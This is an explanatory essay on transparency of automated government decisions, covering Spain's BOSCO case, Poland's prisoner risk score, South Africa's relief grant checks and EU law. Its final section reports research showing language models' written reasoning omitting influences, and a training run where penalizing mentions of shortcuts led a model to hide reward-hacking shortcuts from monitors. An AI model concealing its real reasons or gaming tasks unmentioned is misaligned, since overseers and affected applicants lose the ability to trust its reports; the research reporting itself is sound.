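A government has a good reason to keep its code or criteria secret when publishing them would cause a specific harm that it can't reasonably prevent another way. For example, publication might show people which false statements will escape a check. This reason rarely applies to a program that carries out rules already published in the law. Yet Spain's government spent seven years defending the secrecy of such a program, BOSCO, until its Supreme Court ordered it to release the code.

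### An electricity discount

Electricity companies use BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for "vulnerable consumers". The ministry in charge of energy owns the program, which applies conditions set by royal decree. BOSCO doesn't predict anything or learn from past cases, so it was a black box only because the ministry kept its code secret.

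The discount dates from 2009. After a court ruling in 2016, the government made the conditions stricter, and existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by the European free-software campaign group FSFE, reports that about 2.4 million households had the discount under the old scheme and close to 1.5 million got it after BOSCO's checks, although an estimated 4.5 million met the conditions.

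The fall doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes, because some households no longer qualified and others may never have applied. In September 2026, more than half of the households entitled to the discount still did not receive it, according to CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico*. People can miss out on a benefit for many reasons besides faulty software.

Individual refusals were better evidence. Several rejected applicants contacted Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors the government. One was a widowed pensioner who had applied on the basis of her income. According to FSFE, she was entitled to the discount as a pensioner even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. A program that stopped at the failed income test, before the test for pensioners, would produce this result. She couldn't find out whether that had happened, because BOSCO's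 answers did not include reasons.

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, the results of the ministry's tests, the source code, and any other document explaining how the program worked (Susana de la Sierra Morón, *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, El Derecho). The ministry didn't reply, so Civio complained to Spain's Transparency Council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The council saw no danger to national or public security but accepted that the code was the ministry's intellectual property.

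Later that year, Civio reported that BOSCO contained significant errors that kept eligible people from getting the discount (Civio, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*). It could do this without the code because the conditions for the discount were public. If the decree gives someone the discount and the program refuses it, the program is wrong, whatever its code looks like. Civio also obtained the ministry's test cases and its functional analysis, which describes what the program should do.

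This method can miss mistakes that affect people who never complain, or that arise in combinations of circumstances the ministry never tested. Researchers found the wrong income cap in OpenFisca, for example, only because they could read the code. Civio also wanted to read BOSCO's code to check for further errors.

### Two defeats and a victory

Civio took the case to court and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court's judgment, reproduces the reasons of the second court, the Audiencia Nacional. That court held that intellectual property law protects the state's programs as well as private ones. On security, it relied on a report by the official whose department ran BOSCO. He warned that an attacker could study the code and find a weakness that nobody else knew about, so the ministry's staff and antivirus software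 would probably not notice the attack. The attacker could then:

- read or change data about applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender-based violence;
- try to get into the ministry's other databases;
- use its computers to mine cryptocurrency;
- impersonate the ministry in order to defraud or blackmail people.

Civio adds that an expert from the National Cryptologic Centre said that opening any source code would make a system vulnerable.

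The Audiencia Nacional also thought that applicants kept their legal protection, because BOSCO was only a tool and courts could still review the resulting decision. De la Sierra questions this because a private electricity company makes the final decision about the bill. She expects rejected applicants to have to rely on consumer law instead of challenging an administrative decision in court. In any court, applicants who were refused without reasons also have little basis for an argument.

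On September 11, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled for Civio. It criticized the lower courts for accepting the government's assertions without weighing them against the public interest in this case. The Supreme Court did weigh them, and Civio summarizes how.

The government said disclosure might damage its intellectual property, but never explained how. The court also gave this interest less weight because the state owns BOSCO and doesn't sell it.

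The court accepted that releasing code can create security risks, but reasoned that an agency can usually foresee them and design the program to withstand them. If a general warning of risk were enough to refuse disclosure, it added, nobody could ever obtain public code. It thought disclosure might also improve security, since outsiders can find and report weaknesses, as they did with Spain's contact-tracing app, Radar Covid. Releasing the code would not reveal any applicant's data.

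The case for disclosure was that BOSCO decided automatically without giving reasons, and that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked. The court also pointed to a "multiplier effect", since a mistake in the program can deny the discount to thousands of applicants, while an official who misreads a form harms only one.

Civio asked for all the code or, failing that, the lines that make the decision, so that it could compare them with the law. The court granted the full request, but disclosing only those lines would suit systems with more serious security problems. The lines that compare an income with a limit reveal almost nothing about how to break into a tax database, and they are the ones an applicant most needs.

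Civio says the judgment now applies to every public algorithm that affects citizens. Spanish authorities must now justify secrecy case by case, but they may still win some cases. A program that belongs to a company would lack one feature that counted against the government here, and a program that only advises an official would lack another. The ruling is a precedent only in Spain. FSFE mentions a Dutch case in which parliament was allowed to keep the code of its video-streaming app closed.

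As of early December 2026, there was no known report that the ministry had handed over the code, or of what it showed. The judgment established a right to look for further errors in BOSCO, but it isn't yet evidence that reading the code reveals more than Civio had already found.

### Code that belongs to a company

Teachers in Houston went to court to challenge performance scores calculated by the software firm SAS. Its statistical system, EVAAS, estimates how much each teacher has improved students' test results. SAS did not show its equations and code even to the school district.

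The district admitted that scores could contain mistakes, but it would not promptly correct them. It said it would have to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which could change everyone else's scores. A teacher could prove that the district had credited her with another class's results and still be left with the wrong score. Disclosing the code would not have solved this part of the problem, because the district also needed a way to correct a single teacher's file.

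In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the federal judge wrote that if secret scores made dismissals unfair, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". He did not order SAS to publish anything. The two sides settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

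The judge's distinction is useful well beyond schools. A company may have a right to keep its method secret, but that doesn't give a public agency the right to punish people on the basis of it. The agency chose the product and signed the contract, and it could have chosen a different one. (EU data protection law has its own rules on trade secrets.)

### Poland's prison score

Poland's Prison Service (Służba Więzienna) developed its own tool, PSORR, to estimate the risk that a prisoner will offend again. The service's *REWOLUCYJNY SYSTEM PSORR-PL* quotes a deputy justice minister who called the tool a "leap into the future". PSORR replaced forecasts made by a single prison educator, which could differ for the same prisoner depending on the educator. *PSORR-PL Polish Risk Assesment Tool*, by Lizińczyk, one of the tool's designers, reports that PSORR can draw on about 400 factors and that staff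 had completed over 100,000 assessments by the end of August 2025.

Rzeczpospolita's *Najniższe ryzyko recydywy to 20 proc. Tak działa algorytm oceniający więźniów* describes a program that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending. It assesses everyone with a sentence of at least three months, and does so again before decisions such as a first temporary release or parole. An educator, a psychologist and a security officer each answer the questions independently. The program then gives a risk between 20 and 100 percent, with charts and a written section showing some of the data behind the result.

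In December 2025 Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights asked the justice minister for the code, the complete list of factors, their weights, the rates of false positives and missed cases, and the written opinions of the experts the designers had consulted. RMF24's *Algorytm wpływa na los więźniów?* reports that the ministry refused. But according to Rzeczpospolita, the ministry did not answer, and the foundation went to court over this inaction at the end of July 2026. The difference matters because a court that finds inaction would normally order the ministry to deal with the request, and the ministry could then refuse, which would start a second dispute. In October the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

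The ministry has therefore given no reason for secrecy that a court could weigh the way the Spanish court did. If the Prison Service owns the code of the tool it developed, intellectual property would be a weak reason in Poland too.

The secrecy already prevents outsiders from checking whether the tool's minimum score of 20 percent is correct. A lawyer who represents prisoners told Rzeczpospolita that some of her clients pose no risk at all, yet nobody can score below 20 percent. A specialist in prison law replied that the risk is never zero. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that the minimum should be 20 percent. If 50 out of 1,000 prisoners with the lowest score offended again, their real risk would be 5 percent, and the tool would overstate it fourfold. The ministry could settle the question without releasing any code by publishing a table of how many people at each score later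 reoffended. It should also state exactly what the score predicts. Lizińczyk defines reoffending as committing "the same crime again", though that may only be loose wording.

Judge Tomasz Huminiak, who heads the prison division of a court in Opole, told the newspaper that the result does not bind him. He finds the written part more valuable than the percentage because it shows what staff entered. He also weighs the facts differently depending on the crime. The prospect of a job is crucial for someone who failed to pay child support, but for someone who insulted an officer, it matters more that they have learned to control their temper and have apologized. According to Huminiak, PSORR doesn't make this distinction.

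A judge this careful reduces the harm a bad score can do, but can't eliminate it. When the score is negative and the prison governor recommends release, Huminiak has to check which data went into the program. Like Glenn Rodríguez, he can find a wrong entry but can't calculate how much it changed the result. *Tajny algorytm decyduje o wolności więźniów. Rząd milczy, sprawa w sądzie* (Spider's Web, 2026) quotes the foundation's complaint that prisoners and their lawyers can't effectively challenge the score for this reason.

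### Would people cheat?

A more serious argument for secrecy is that people who know the rules will cheat. CNAF relied on it before it finally published its model. How strong it is depends mostly on the inputs, and the factors that Lizińczyk lists for PSORR include all the kinds in this table:

| Kind of input | Examples from PSORR | What a prisoner who knows the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts a person can't change | Age at first offense, earlier convictions | Point out errors |
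| Facts that change only if the person's situation really changes | Permanent employment, participation in therapy | Find a job or start therapy |
| Things a person merely declares or displays | Attitude toward victims, motivation to change | Pretend |

Publishing the weights of the facts in the first row can't lead to cheating, so cheating is no reason to hide them. Cheating is a real danger in the last row. PSORR's three assessors may notice a performance that one person would miss, but a prisoner can rehearse for all three.

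The middle row is more complicated. If therapy makes people less likely to reoffend, publishing its weight encourages what the prison wants. But attendance may only identify people who were already determined to change. Once everybody attends to improve their score, attendance no longer identifies those people, and the model predicts less well even though nobody has lied.

An agency can also move an input from one row to another by changing its source. Income declared on a form becomes a checked fact if the agency gets it from the employer instead, as is now usual in France. BOSCO was connected to data from the tax and social security authorities, and anyone could read its conditions in the decree, so its code would have helped a cheat very little.

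Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification* (2016), treat it as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule, and then each person changes their inputs if the better result is worth more to them than what they give up to make the change. The institution should choose its rule with these reactions in mind.

Suppose a housing office gives priority to applicants with at least 10 points. Priority is worth 550 euros to each applicant, and each false point costs 100 euros in effort and the risk of a penalty. An applicant with 5 true points gains by lying, because the 5 false points needed cost only 500 euros. An applicant with 4 true points would need 6 false ones, which cost 600 euros, and so has no reason to lie. Everyone with at least 5 true points therefore gets priority, although the office meant to help only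 people with at least 10.

The office could raise the threshold to 15. An applicant with 10 true points would still gain by adding 5 false ones, but an applicant with 9 would not gain by adding 6, so the right people would get priority again. But applicants with 10 to 14 true points would have to lie to get the priority the office meant to give them, and the honest ones would lose it. If the office instead checked documents so thoroughly that each false point cost an applicant 600 euros, nobody would gain by lying. It could then publish the threshold of 10 and keep to it.

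Secrecy would also stop some of the lying, because some applicants would not know how many points they needed. Others would find out from a paid adviser or a former employee, and these are unlikely to be the neediest applicants. A threshold of 10 would then let in the informed liars, while a threshold of 15 would exclude people with 10 true points who didn't know they were expected to exaggerate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues call the extra errors an institution makes by hiding its rule the "price of opacity", and prove that it is above zero under certain conditions.

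Secrecy is easiest to defend when an agency is choosing whom to check and can check only a few people. If people knew that a tax office examined every deduction above 5,000 euros, some would claim 4,990. The office could publish the threshold and check smaller claims at random, but it might need to check many. If a false claim saves 1,000 euros and being caught costs 4,000, cheating pays on average unless the office checks at least one claim in five.

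In that situation, I think a tax office may keep the threshold secret while it is in use. It doesn't need to hide the list of inputs or its error rates, and it can let an independent auditor see the threshold at any time. It can also publish old thresholds, much as the French commission required CNAF to release old versions of its code. This reasoning doesn't cover the rule that decides how much tax a person owes, because people must know that rule to obey it.

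### Proof without disclosure

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair. It may not be sufficient because even experts can't always predict from code what a program will do, and outsiders don't know whether the agency ran the version it published. If a program draws lots, an official could also run it repeatedly until a friend won, and the code would not reveal this.

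They think it is often unnecessary because an agency can use cryptography to prove that it applied one rule to everybody, without showing the rule. In simplified form, an agency would do the following:

1. Before anyone applies, it combines its rule with a long random number and runs both through a function that turns any text into a short string of characters. It publishes this string, which cryptographers call a commitment. Nobody can work out the rule from it, and the agency can't later find a different rule that gives the same string.
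2. It makes a similar commitment to each applicant's inputs and result. It gives the applicant the random number for their own file, so that they can check which inputs it used.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof for each case. This is a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed result, but reveals nothing else about the rule.
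4. If a court or auditor demands the rule, the agency hands it over with its random number. The court can repeat the first step and see whether it gets the published string.

Suppose the rule sets an income limit of $1,200 and an official secretly lowers it to $1,100 for one applicant. The altered rule doesn't match the commitment, so the agency can't produce a valid proof for a refusal based on it. For a lottery, the agency must also fix a source of random numbers that neither it nor the applicants can control.

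These proofs show that a rule was applied consistently, not that the rule is right. If BOSCO's rule failed to test whether widowed pensioners qualified, every proof would still be valid, because the program applied the same wrong rule to everyone. A widowed pensioner would learn that the ministry had used her correct income and treated her like other applicants, but she would still need to know that the rule had ignored her pension.

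Kroll and colleagues recognize that consistency isn't enough for fairness. An agency can also prove that its secret rule has a particular property, such as never using an applicant's sex, but someone has to specify the property first. For BOSCO, the list of properties would have to include "every pensioner who meets the decree's conditions gets the discount" and a similar statement for each of the other groups. A complete list would amount to the eligibility rules, which were public from the start, so the ministry would do a lot of work without keeping anything secret.

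The method would be more useful to the tax office with its secret threshold. The office could publish a commitment in January, prove during the year that it had not changed the threshold for anyone, and reveal the figure once the checks were over. Commitments could also help agencies that do publish their code. Even if Civio receives all of BOSCO's code, it will still need a way to confirm that the ministry runs the same version when the next pensioner applies.

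## What has to be built in before the system decides anything?

Before a system decides its first case, the agency has to settle how it will store the data and steps behind each result, who may see them, and how a person can correct them. Building in these features at the start costs much less than adding them later. South Africa's government left most of them out of a grant for people with almost no income. Its lawyers now argue that if a court orders changes, payments will stop while the agency redesigns the program.

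### What an agency can't add later

A system has to store its inputs from its first decision, because an agency can publish a formula years later but can't show anyone an input it never stored. Suppose an office refuses a claimant in March because a tax database lists her as employed, and the tax authority deletes the outdated entry in May. When she appeals in June, the office runs the program again and finds that she qualifies. Without the stored input, nobody can tell whether the refusal came from the old entry, a fault in the program or an earlier version of the rules, so the office doesn't know how many other people it refused for the same reason.

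A missing record can also cause an agency to lose in court. In November 2026, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal set aside a municipality's decision to rehire a water board that it had dismissed seven weeks earlier for poor performance. One reason, according to ENSafrica's *Water, Sewage And A Rushed Re-appointment* (2026), was that the municipality produced no record explaining its choice. An agency that can't reconstruct an automated refusal is in much the same position, although this case didn't involve software.

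Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each record takes 2 kilobytes and an agency assesses 15 million people every month, a year of records comes to 360 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Protecting the records is harder. They contain people's bank and tax data, so the agency has to decide who may open them and when to delete them.

Contracts for closed products, such as Houston's teacher scores, are also hard to change later. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. Afterward, switching suppliers means new software and new training, so the existing supplier can more easily refuse when the agency asks to see the code.

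Meanwhile the system keeps deciding cases. Spain's government defended BOSCO's secrecy for seven years, and South Africa's courts have been dealing with the relief grant since 2023.

### Any deposit could count as income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month, about $23. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online, and a program has compared their details with government databases and asked their banks how much money came in during the month. The limit has been 624 rand since August 2022. The High Court's judgment, High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), describes a bank check that amounts to one line:

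if deposits in the month > 624 rand, refuse

Anyone can understand this rule, but a deposit is not the same as income. Two lawyers involved in the appeal give an example in Daily Maverick: an unemployed person collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral, applies for the grant a week later, and is refused because of the deposits. The same could happen to someone who borrows money or lets a relative without a bank account use theirs.

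If the bank check and the databases disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Both sides accepted in court that the databases also had faults. People stayed on the lists of the tax authority or the unemployment fund long after they should have come off. Applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from adding information they had not given when they applied, and on the application form they could only answer the questions asked. The person with the funeral money could know exactly why the program had refused the grant and still have no way to explain the deposit. Glenn Rodríguez, by contrast, could point to the mistake but could not see the system's logic.

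It is unclear how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Critics often cite the fall in approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the new regulations took effect in April 2022, but applications fell just as steeply, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved was 69 percent both times. The fall in approvals therefore reflects people not applying more than it reflects the bank check. Some may have been unable to apply online, and others may have given up because the income limit dropped from 595 to 350 rand at the same time. The plaintiffs also cited a 2021 estimate that the program wrongly rejected 35 percent of eligible claimants, but that estimate concerned outdated employment data and predates the 2022 rules.

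On January 23, 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled that it was unconstitutional to use the bank check, the database checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence. He held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. He agreed that a program this large needs safeguards against fraud, but concluded that the government was using these checks to limit the number of recipients. If he is right, the exclusions were more than an oversight, and a better design process would not have prevented them by itself. But it would have made them harder to defend, because someone would have had to write down that a gift for a funeral counts as income.

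The government appealed, which in South Africa normally suspends such an order. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports on the hearing of August 25, 2026. The social development department's lawyer said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, far more than its staff could handle, and that payments would stop if the court changed the checks. He added that refused applicants learn why and can update the relevant database. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that up to 33 percent of applicants may be wrongly excluded, and that the agency receives a million appeals a month and refuses 99 percent of them.

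The plaintiffs argue that appeals repeat the checks that led to the refusal, according to Daily Maverick. If so, the appeals are not an independent review, and a 99 percent refusal rate gives the government almost no evidence that its original decisions were right.

Twala relied mainly on the rights to equality and social assistance. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organization that joined the case as a friend of the court, wants the judges to go further. It argued that an automated decision about someone's survival also requires reasons that are specific to that person and that they can understand.

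The court had still not ruled by November 25, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), and no judgment was known as of early December 2026. About 8 million people receive the current grant, and the delay now also holds up its permanent replacement. The social development department has finished its work on the new policy, but the Treasury has insisted that it wait for the ruling because the policy builds on the disputed rules.

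### The price of openness

Delay can harm the people a system is meant to help. If South Africa had spent six months perfecting its checks in 2020, each recipient would have gone without 2,100 rand in the middle of a pandemic. A crude check was defensible in that emergency. But the emergency doesn't explain why the government, after it had had time to improve the system, barred new evidence on appeal in August 2021 and made online applications compulsory in 2022.

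Corrections also require staff. If a million people a month explained a deposit or disputed a database entry, and an official needed ten minutes for each, the work would take about 167,000 hours a month, or some 1,040 full-time officials. At 400,000 rand a year each, they would cost a little over 400 million rand, slightly more than 1 percent of the grant's budget. These figures are based on my assumptions, and difficult cases would take longer, but the cost is not out of proportion to the program.

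The court case involves a much larger sum. The Treasury estimates that the grant's yearly cost could rise from about 36 billion to 74 billion rand if the ruling stands, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Most of this increase is not a cost of openness, because the ruling also covers the income limit and the size of the grant, and the state already owes the grant to people who meet the conditions. A government that can't afford a benefit should say so in the rules, where parliament and the courts can judge the decision, rather than save money through faulty checks.

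Openness may also leave agencies with fewer products to choose from. *Government automated-decision-making*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that transparency demands could discourage companies from bidding for public contracts, and mentions confidentiality agreements that already prevent disclosure. For decisions that use tables of data, the loss is usually small, since an agency can write the rules itself or train a readable model that predicts about as well as an opaque one.

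An agency has fewer choices for scanned letters, but it could still buy a closed product to transcribe a letter, show the applicant the transcription, and keep the rule that decides the case in its own code. It could also ask every bidder for two prices, one with full disclosure and one without, so that it knows what openness costs before deciding whether to give it up.

### Legal duties to explain

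French law comes closest to requiring a decision record. Besides notifying a person that an algorithm helped make a decision about them, an agency must provide the following on request, in a form the person can understand:

- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to this person's case;
- the operations the program carried out;
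- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision.

An agency can't answer such a request reliably unless it stored the inputs and the version of the rules when it made the decision. The law exempts legally protected secrets. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required notice has been void.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, added two limits in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. If an agency can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the only basis for a decision about an individual. Nor may it rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. If a program retrained itself every night on the latest results, for example, a person refused on Tuesday might have qualified on Monday, although no official had chosen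 or seen the new weights. The agency may still use a model trained on data if it approves each version, as the family benefits fund does when it keeps its model's weights fixed for years. Both limits apply only where the algorithm is the only basis for a decision, so an agency can avoid them by having an official make the decision, even one who nearly always follows the algorithm's result.

Enforcement has been weak. Domagala, Pénicaud and Chignard, who were working on transparency for the British and French governments, wrote in *Open Algorithms* (2021) that sanctions were not systematic and that few people in France appealed or asked for information. Some agencies did not realize that the law applied to them. When an official asked about algorithms, many answered, "we don't have algorithms, we don't have super-machines". The official got further by asking whether they had any procedure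 that took in data and produced a result that informed a decision.

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

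The court thus accepts something like a counterfactual, but it also emphasizes the procedure actually used, which is difficult for an agency that has only an after-the-fact explanation. An agency with a points card can satisfy both requirements on half a page. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

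The EU's AI Act adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the results. Article 86 gives affected people, such as benefit claimants, a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

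An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed the timetable in July 2026. Article 13 will now apply to benefit systems from December 2, 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The postponement does not cover the chapter containing Article 86, the right to an explanation. That right seems to apply already, because the Act's general starting date remains August 2, 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so an agency could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

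The high-risk rules generally cover a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities must still make their older systems comply, and the 2024 version of the Act gave them until August 2030. An agency that launches a black-box system in November 2027 might therefore have almost three years before it must comply.

The Act also leaves out most programs that only apply rules written by people. It probably wouldn't cover a check as simple as South Africa's, even though such a check can affect millions. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, is broader because it includes rule-based programs. Before launch, an agency must assess the system's possible effects and publish the assessment. It has to explain more when the effects are more serious, and at the higher impact levels it must explain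 every refusal. If the agency buys the software, it must keep the right to examine and test it and to let outsiders audit it. Other governments could copy this last duty most easily, since it needs only a few lines in a contract. The assessment alone is less useful to individuals, as applicants found when they struggled to understand Canada's visa decisions.

### Public registers

Britain relies on published descriptions of its systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed records online. Arriagada and Garrido (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, compared these records with two other registers:

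| Register | Who runs it | Systems listed | Facts about each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algoritmos Públicos, Chile | A university | 101 | 17 to 19 |
| Public Sector Tech Watch, EU | European Commission | 1,666 | 46 |
| Algorithmic Transparency Records, UK | National government | 9 | 37 to 72 |

The 2024 figures suggest that a register can cover many systems briefly or a few in depth, though Britain's was short partly because the duty to publish was recent. A journalist who wants to know which agencies score people needs a long list, while an auditor examining one system needs detail.

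There are only about 80 such registers in the world, and keeping one accurate costs money, but a good register can save an agency from answering the same question hundreds of times. Refused applicants can't find out from it which data the agency used about them, so it doesn't replace a decision record. Each refusal letter could at least link to the system's entry in the register.

### From the list of inputs to the first decision

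An agency should start by listing every input with its legal definition, its source, its usual age and the person who can correct it. For South Africa's grant, one entry would have read "income: total deposits, from the bank". A lawyer comparing the definition with the source could have asked, before anyone wrote a program, whether deposits from loans or for funerals counted as income.

The next step is to choose the simplest model that does the job. Rules are enough to decide who meets the conditions for a grant. If the agency has to predict something, it should compare readable models with a black box on its own data. Sometimes the program should leave a question open. A bank statement can't show why money arrived, so the program should ask the applicant about an unusual deposit before it refuses an application.

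Then the agency designs the decision record. Here is an invented one for a relief grant with the same limit of 624 rand:

| Part of the record | What the agency stores |
|---|---|
| Case | Application number; month assessed: June 2026 |
| First input | Wage of 2,400 rand a month, from the tax authority; employer's last report February 28; retrieved July 1 |
| Second input | Deposit of 500 rand on June 9, from the bank; applicant's explanation: gift from her sister |
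| Rules | Version 12, in force since April 1; limit 624 rand |
| Steps | The wage counts: 2,400. The gift does not count: 0. Total: 2,400, which is above 624 |
| Result | Refused on July 2 by the program; no official took part |
| Corrections | None so far |

The date of the employer's report is the most useful entry because the program treated a job reported in February as current in July. The applicant may be the only person who knows that the job had ended.

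The agency should test the system before relying on it. The test cases should include amounts just above and below the limit, shared accounts, loans and jobs that have ended. Officials should then contact 500 randomly chosen people the program would refuse and check their circumstances. If a third of the refusals were wrong, this trial would find about 165 mistakes and estimate the error rate to within roughly four percentage points. In South Africa, such a trial could have taken a few weeks to answer a question that the country's lawyers were still disputing in 2026.

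Before launch, the agency publishes the rules, the test results and the code in a form that people can use. In 2016, France released the code for its university admissions system as scanned pages, so programmers had to retype it before they could run it. Each later version needs its own number and date so people can match it with the version named in their records.

Finally, people need a way to correct their data without relying on the database that caused the mistake. They should be able to submit new evidence, including by phone or in person. The agency should pass each correction on to the source, or it may refuse the same person again after next month's check. Judge Twala called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's databases up to date. The agency should also count the corrections to each input, because hundreds of complaints about old jobs point to a fault in the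 employment data.

The notice below is for the woman in the sample record. It covers the four points in French law and, as the EU's Court of Justice suggested, tells her what would change the result. It leaves out everything else because too much detail can backfire. Domagala and colleagues report that when French ship inspectors tried out explanations of a risk model, some were so overwhelmed that they blindly trusted the data scientists.

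> **We have refused your relief grant for June 2026**
>
> You can get the grant if your income for the month is 624 rand or less. We counted a wage of 2,400 rand from Bright Cleaning. This figure comes from the tax authority. Your employer last reported it on February 28, and we assumed that you still have this job.
>
> We did not count the 500 rand you received on June 9, which you told us was a gift from your sister.
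>
> A computer program made this decision. No official has checked it.
>
> **Is something wrong?** If you no longer had this job in June, your income was 0 rand and you qualify. Tell us by September 30, online, by phone or at any of our offices. You can send new evidence, such as a letter from your employer or your June bank statement. If you have no documents, tell us what happened and we will contact the employer.
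>
> An official will look at your case and answer within 10 working days. If you qualify, we will pay you the full grant for June and ask the tax authority to correct its records.
>
> You can also ask for free copies of the full record of this decision and the rules we used (version 12).

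## Can a language model take part in a white-box decision?

A language model can help prepare a white-box decision, but it can't supply the decision's logic. It can find facts in a letter or draft a rule as code, and people can check both before a readable program decides the case. Its own steps stay hidden even when anyone can download the model, and the reasoning it writes out may omit what influenced its answer.

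### Why public weights don't open the box

A language model continues a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These pass through many layers of calculation, and the last layer gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculations use weights, usually billions of numbers that the model learns in training.

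Publishing the weights shows their values but not what any of them is for. On a points card, a weight belongs to a named input, such as income, but most weights in a language model connect two unnamed places inside the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can also belong to many circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a task) and do something different in each. Reading all the weights is also impractical, since a person who read one a second would need about 250 years to get through a model with eight billion.

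Researchers can try to trace how a network arrived at a particular answer. But according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, July '25*, a leading method for doing this could explain the answers to only a minority of the prompts researchers tried.

Public weights are still useful to an agency. They can let it process sensitive data that it could not send to a company's closed model, as Rystrøm and colleagues note. The agency can also keep one version of the model unchanged to rerun old cases with corrected facts.

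Spain's courts are an example of how governments use such tools in 2026. El Derecho's *Justicia incorpora soluciones de inteligencia artificial y robotización* lists software that classifies court documents, extracts the main facts, writes summaries, removes personal data, transcribes recordings and translates. Some of this software may not be built on language models. Another project automates part of the paperwork for debt claims, and in Murcia these cases now take 161 fewer days on average.

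In February 2026, Spain's Senate recommended automating all "mass and repetitive" civil procedures, including uncontested divorces and debt claims, according to El Periódico's *Que la IA resuelva tu divorcio* (2026). The Senate also said the software's inner workings must be transparent, to protect the right to a defense. A language model that ruled on these cases could not meet that condition, but a program with written rules could, at least when nobody disputes the facts.

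### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the heating subsidy, a model might write that the applicant's income is $1,450, that the limit for pensioners is $1,600, and that she therefore qualifies. This looks like the trace of a rules program, in which the listed steps produce the result, but a language model's written steps are only one influence on its answer. Anything else in the file may also affect the answer.

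To test for this, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option A. If the model switches to A, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with public weights. Among 10,276 answers that a hint had influenced, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. These figures depend partly on how the answers are judged. For one system, a language model's judgments gave a rate of 81 percent, while a different procedure gave 72 percent.

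The answer a user sees is less complete than the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 such cases. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in another 11.8 percent neither mentioned it. An agency that copied only the final answer into its refusal letters would therefore be using the less reliable text.

Suppose a claimant's file contains an old note from a caseworker who suspected her of working on the side. A model recommends refusal because of the note, but its written reasoning includes only a gap in her income records. She could spend months tracking down the missing records and be refused again.

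Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

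A public agency could easily make the same mistake. If it penalized a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a claimant's nationality, the model might learn to use nationality without mentioning it. An agency that buys a model should ask whether the developer trained it this way. Google avoids training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

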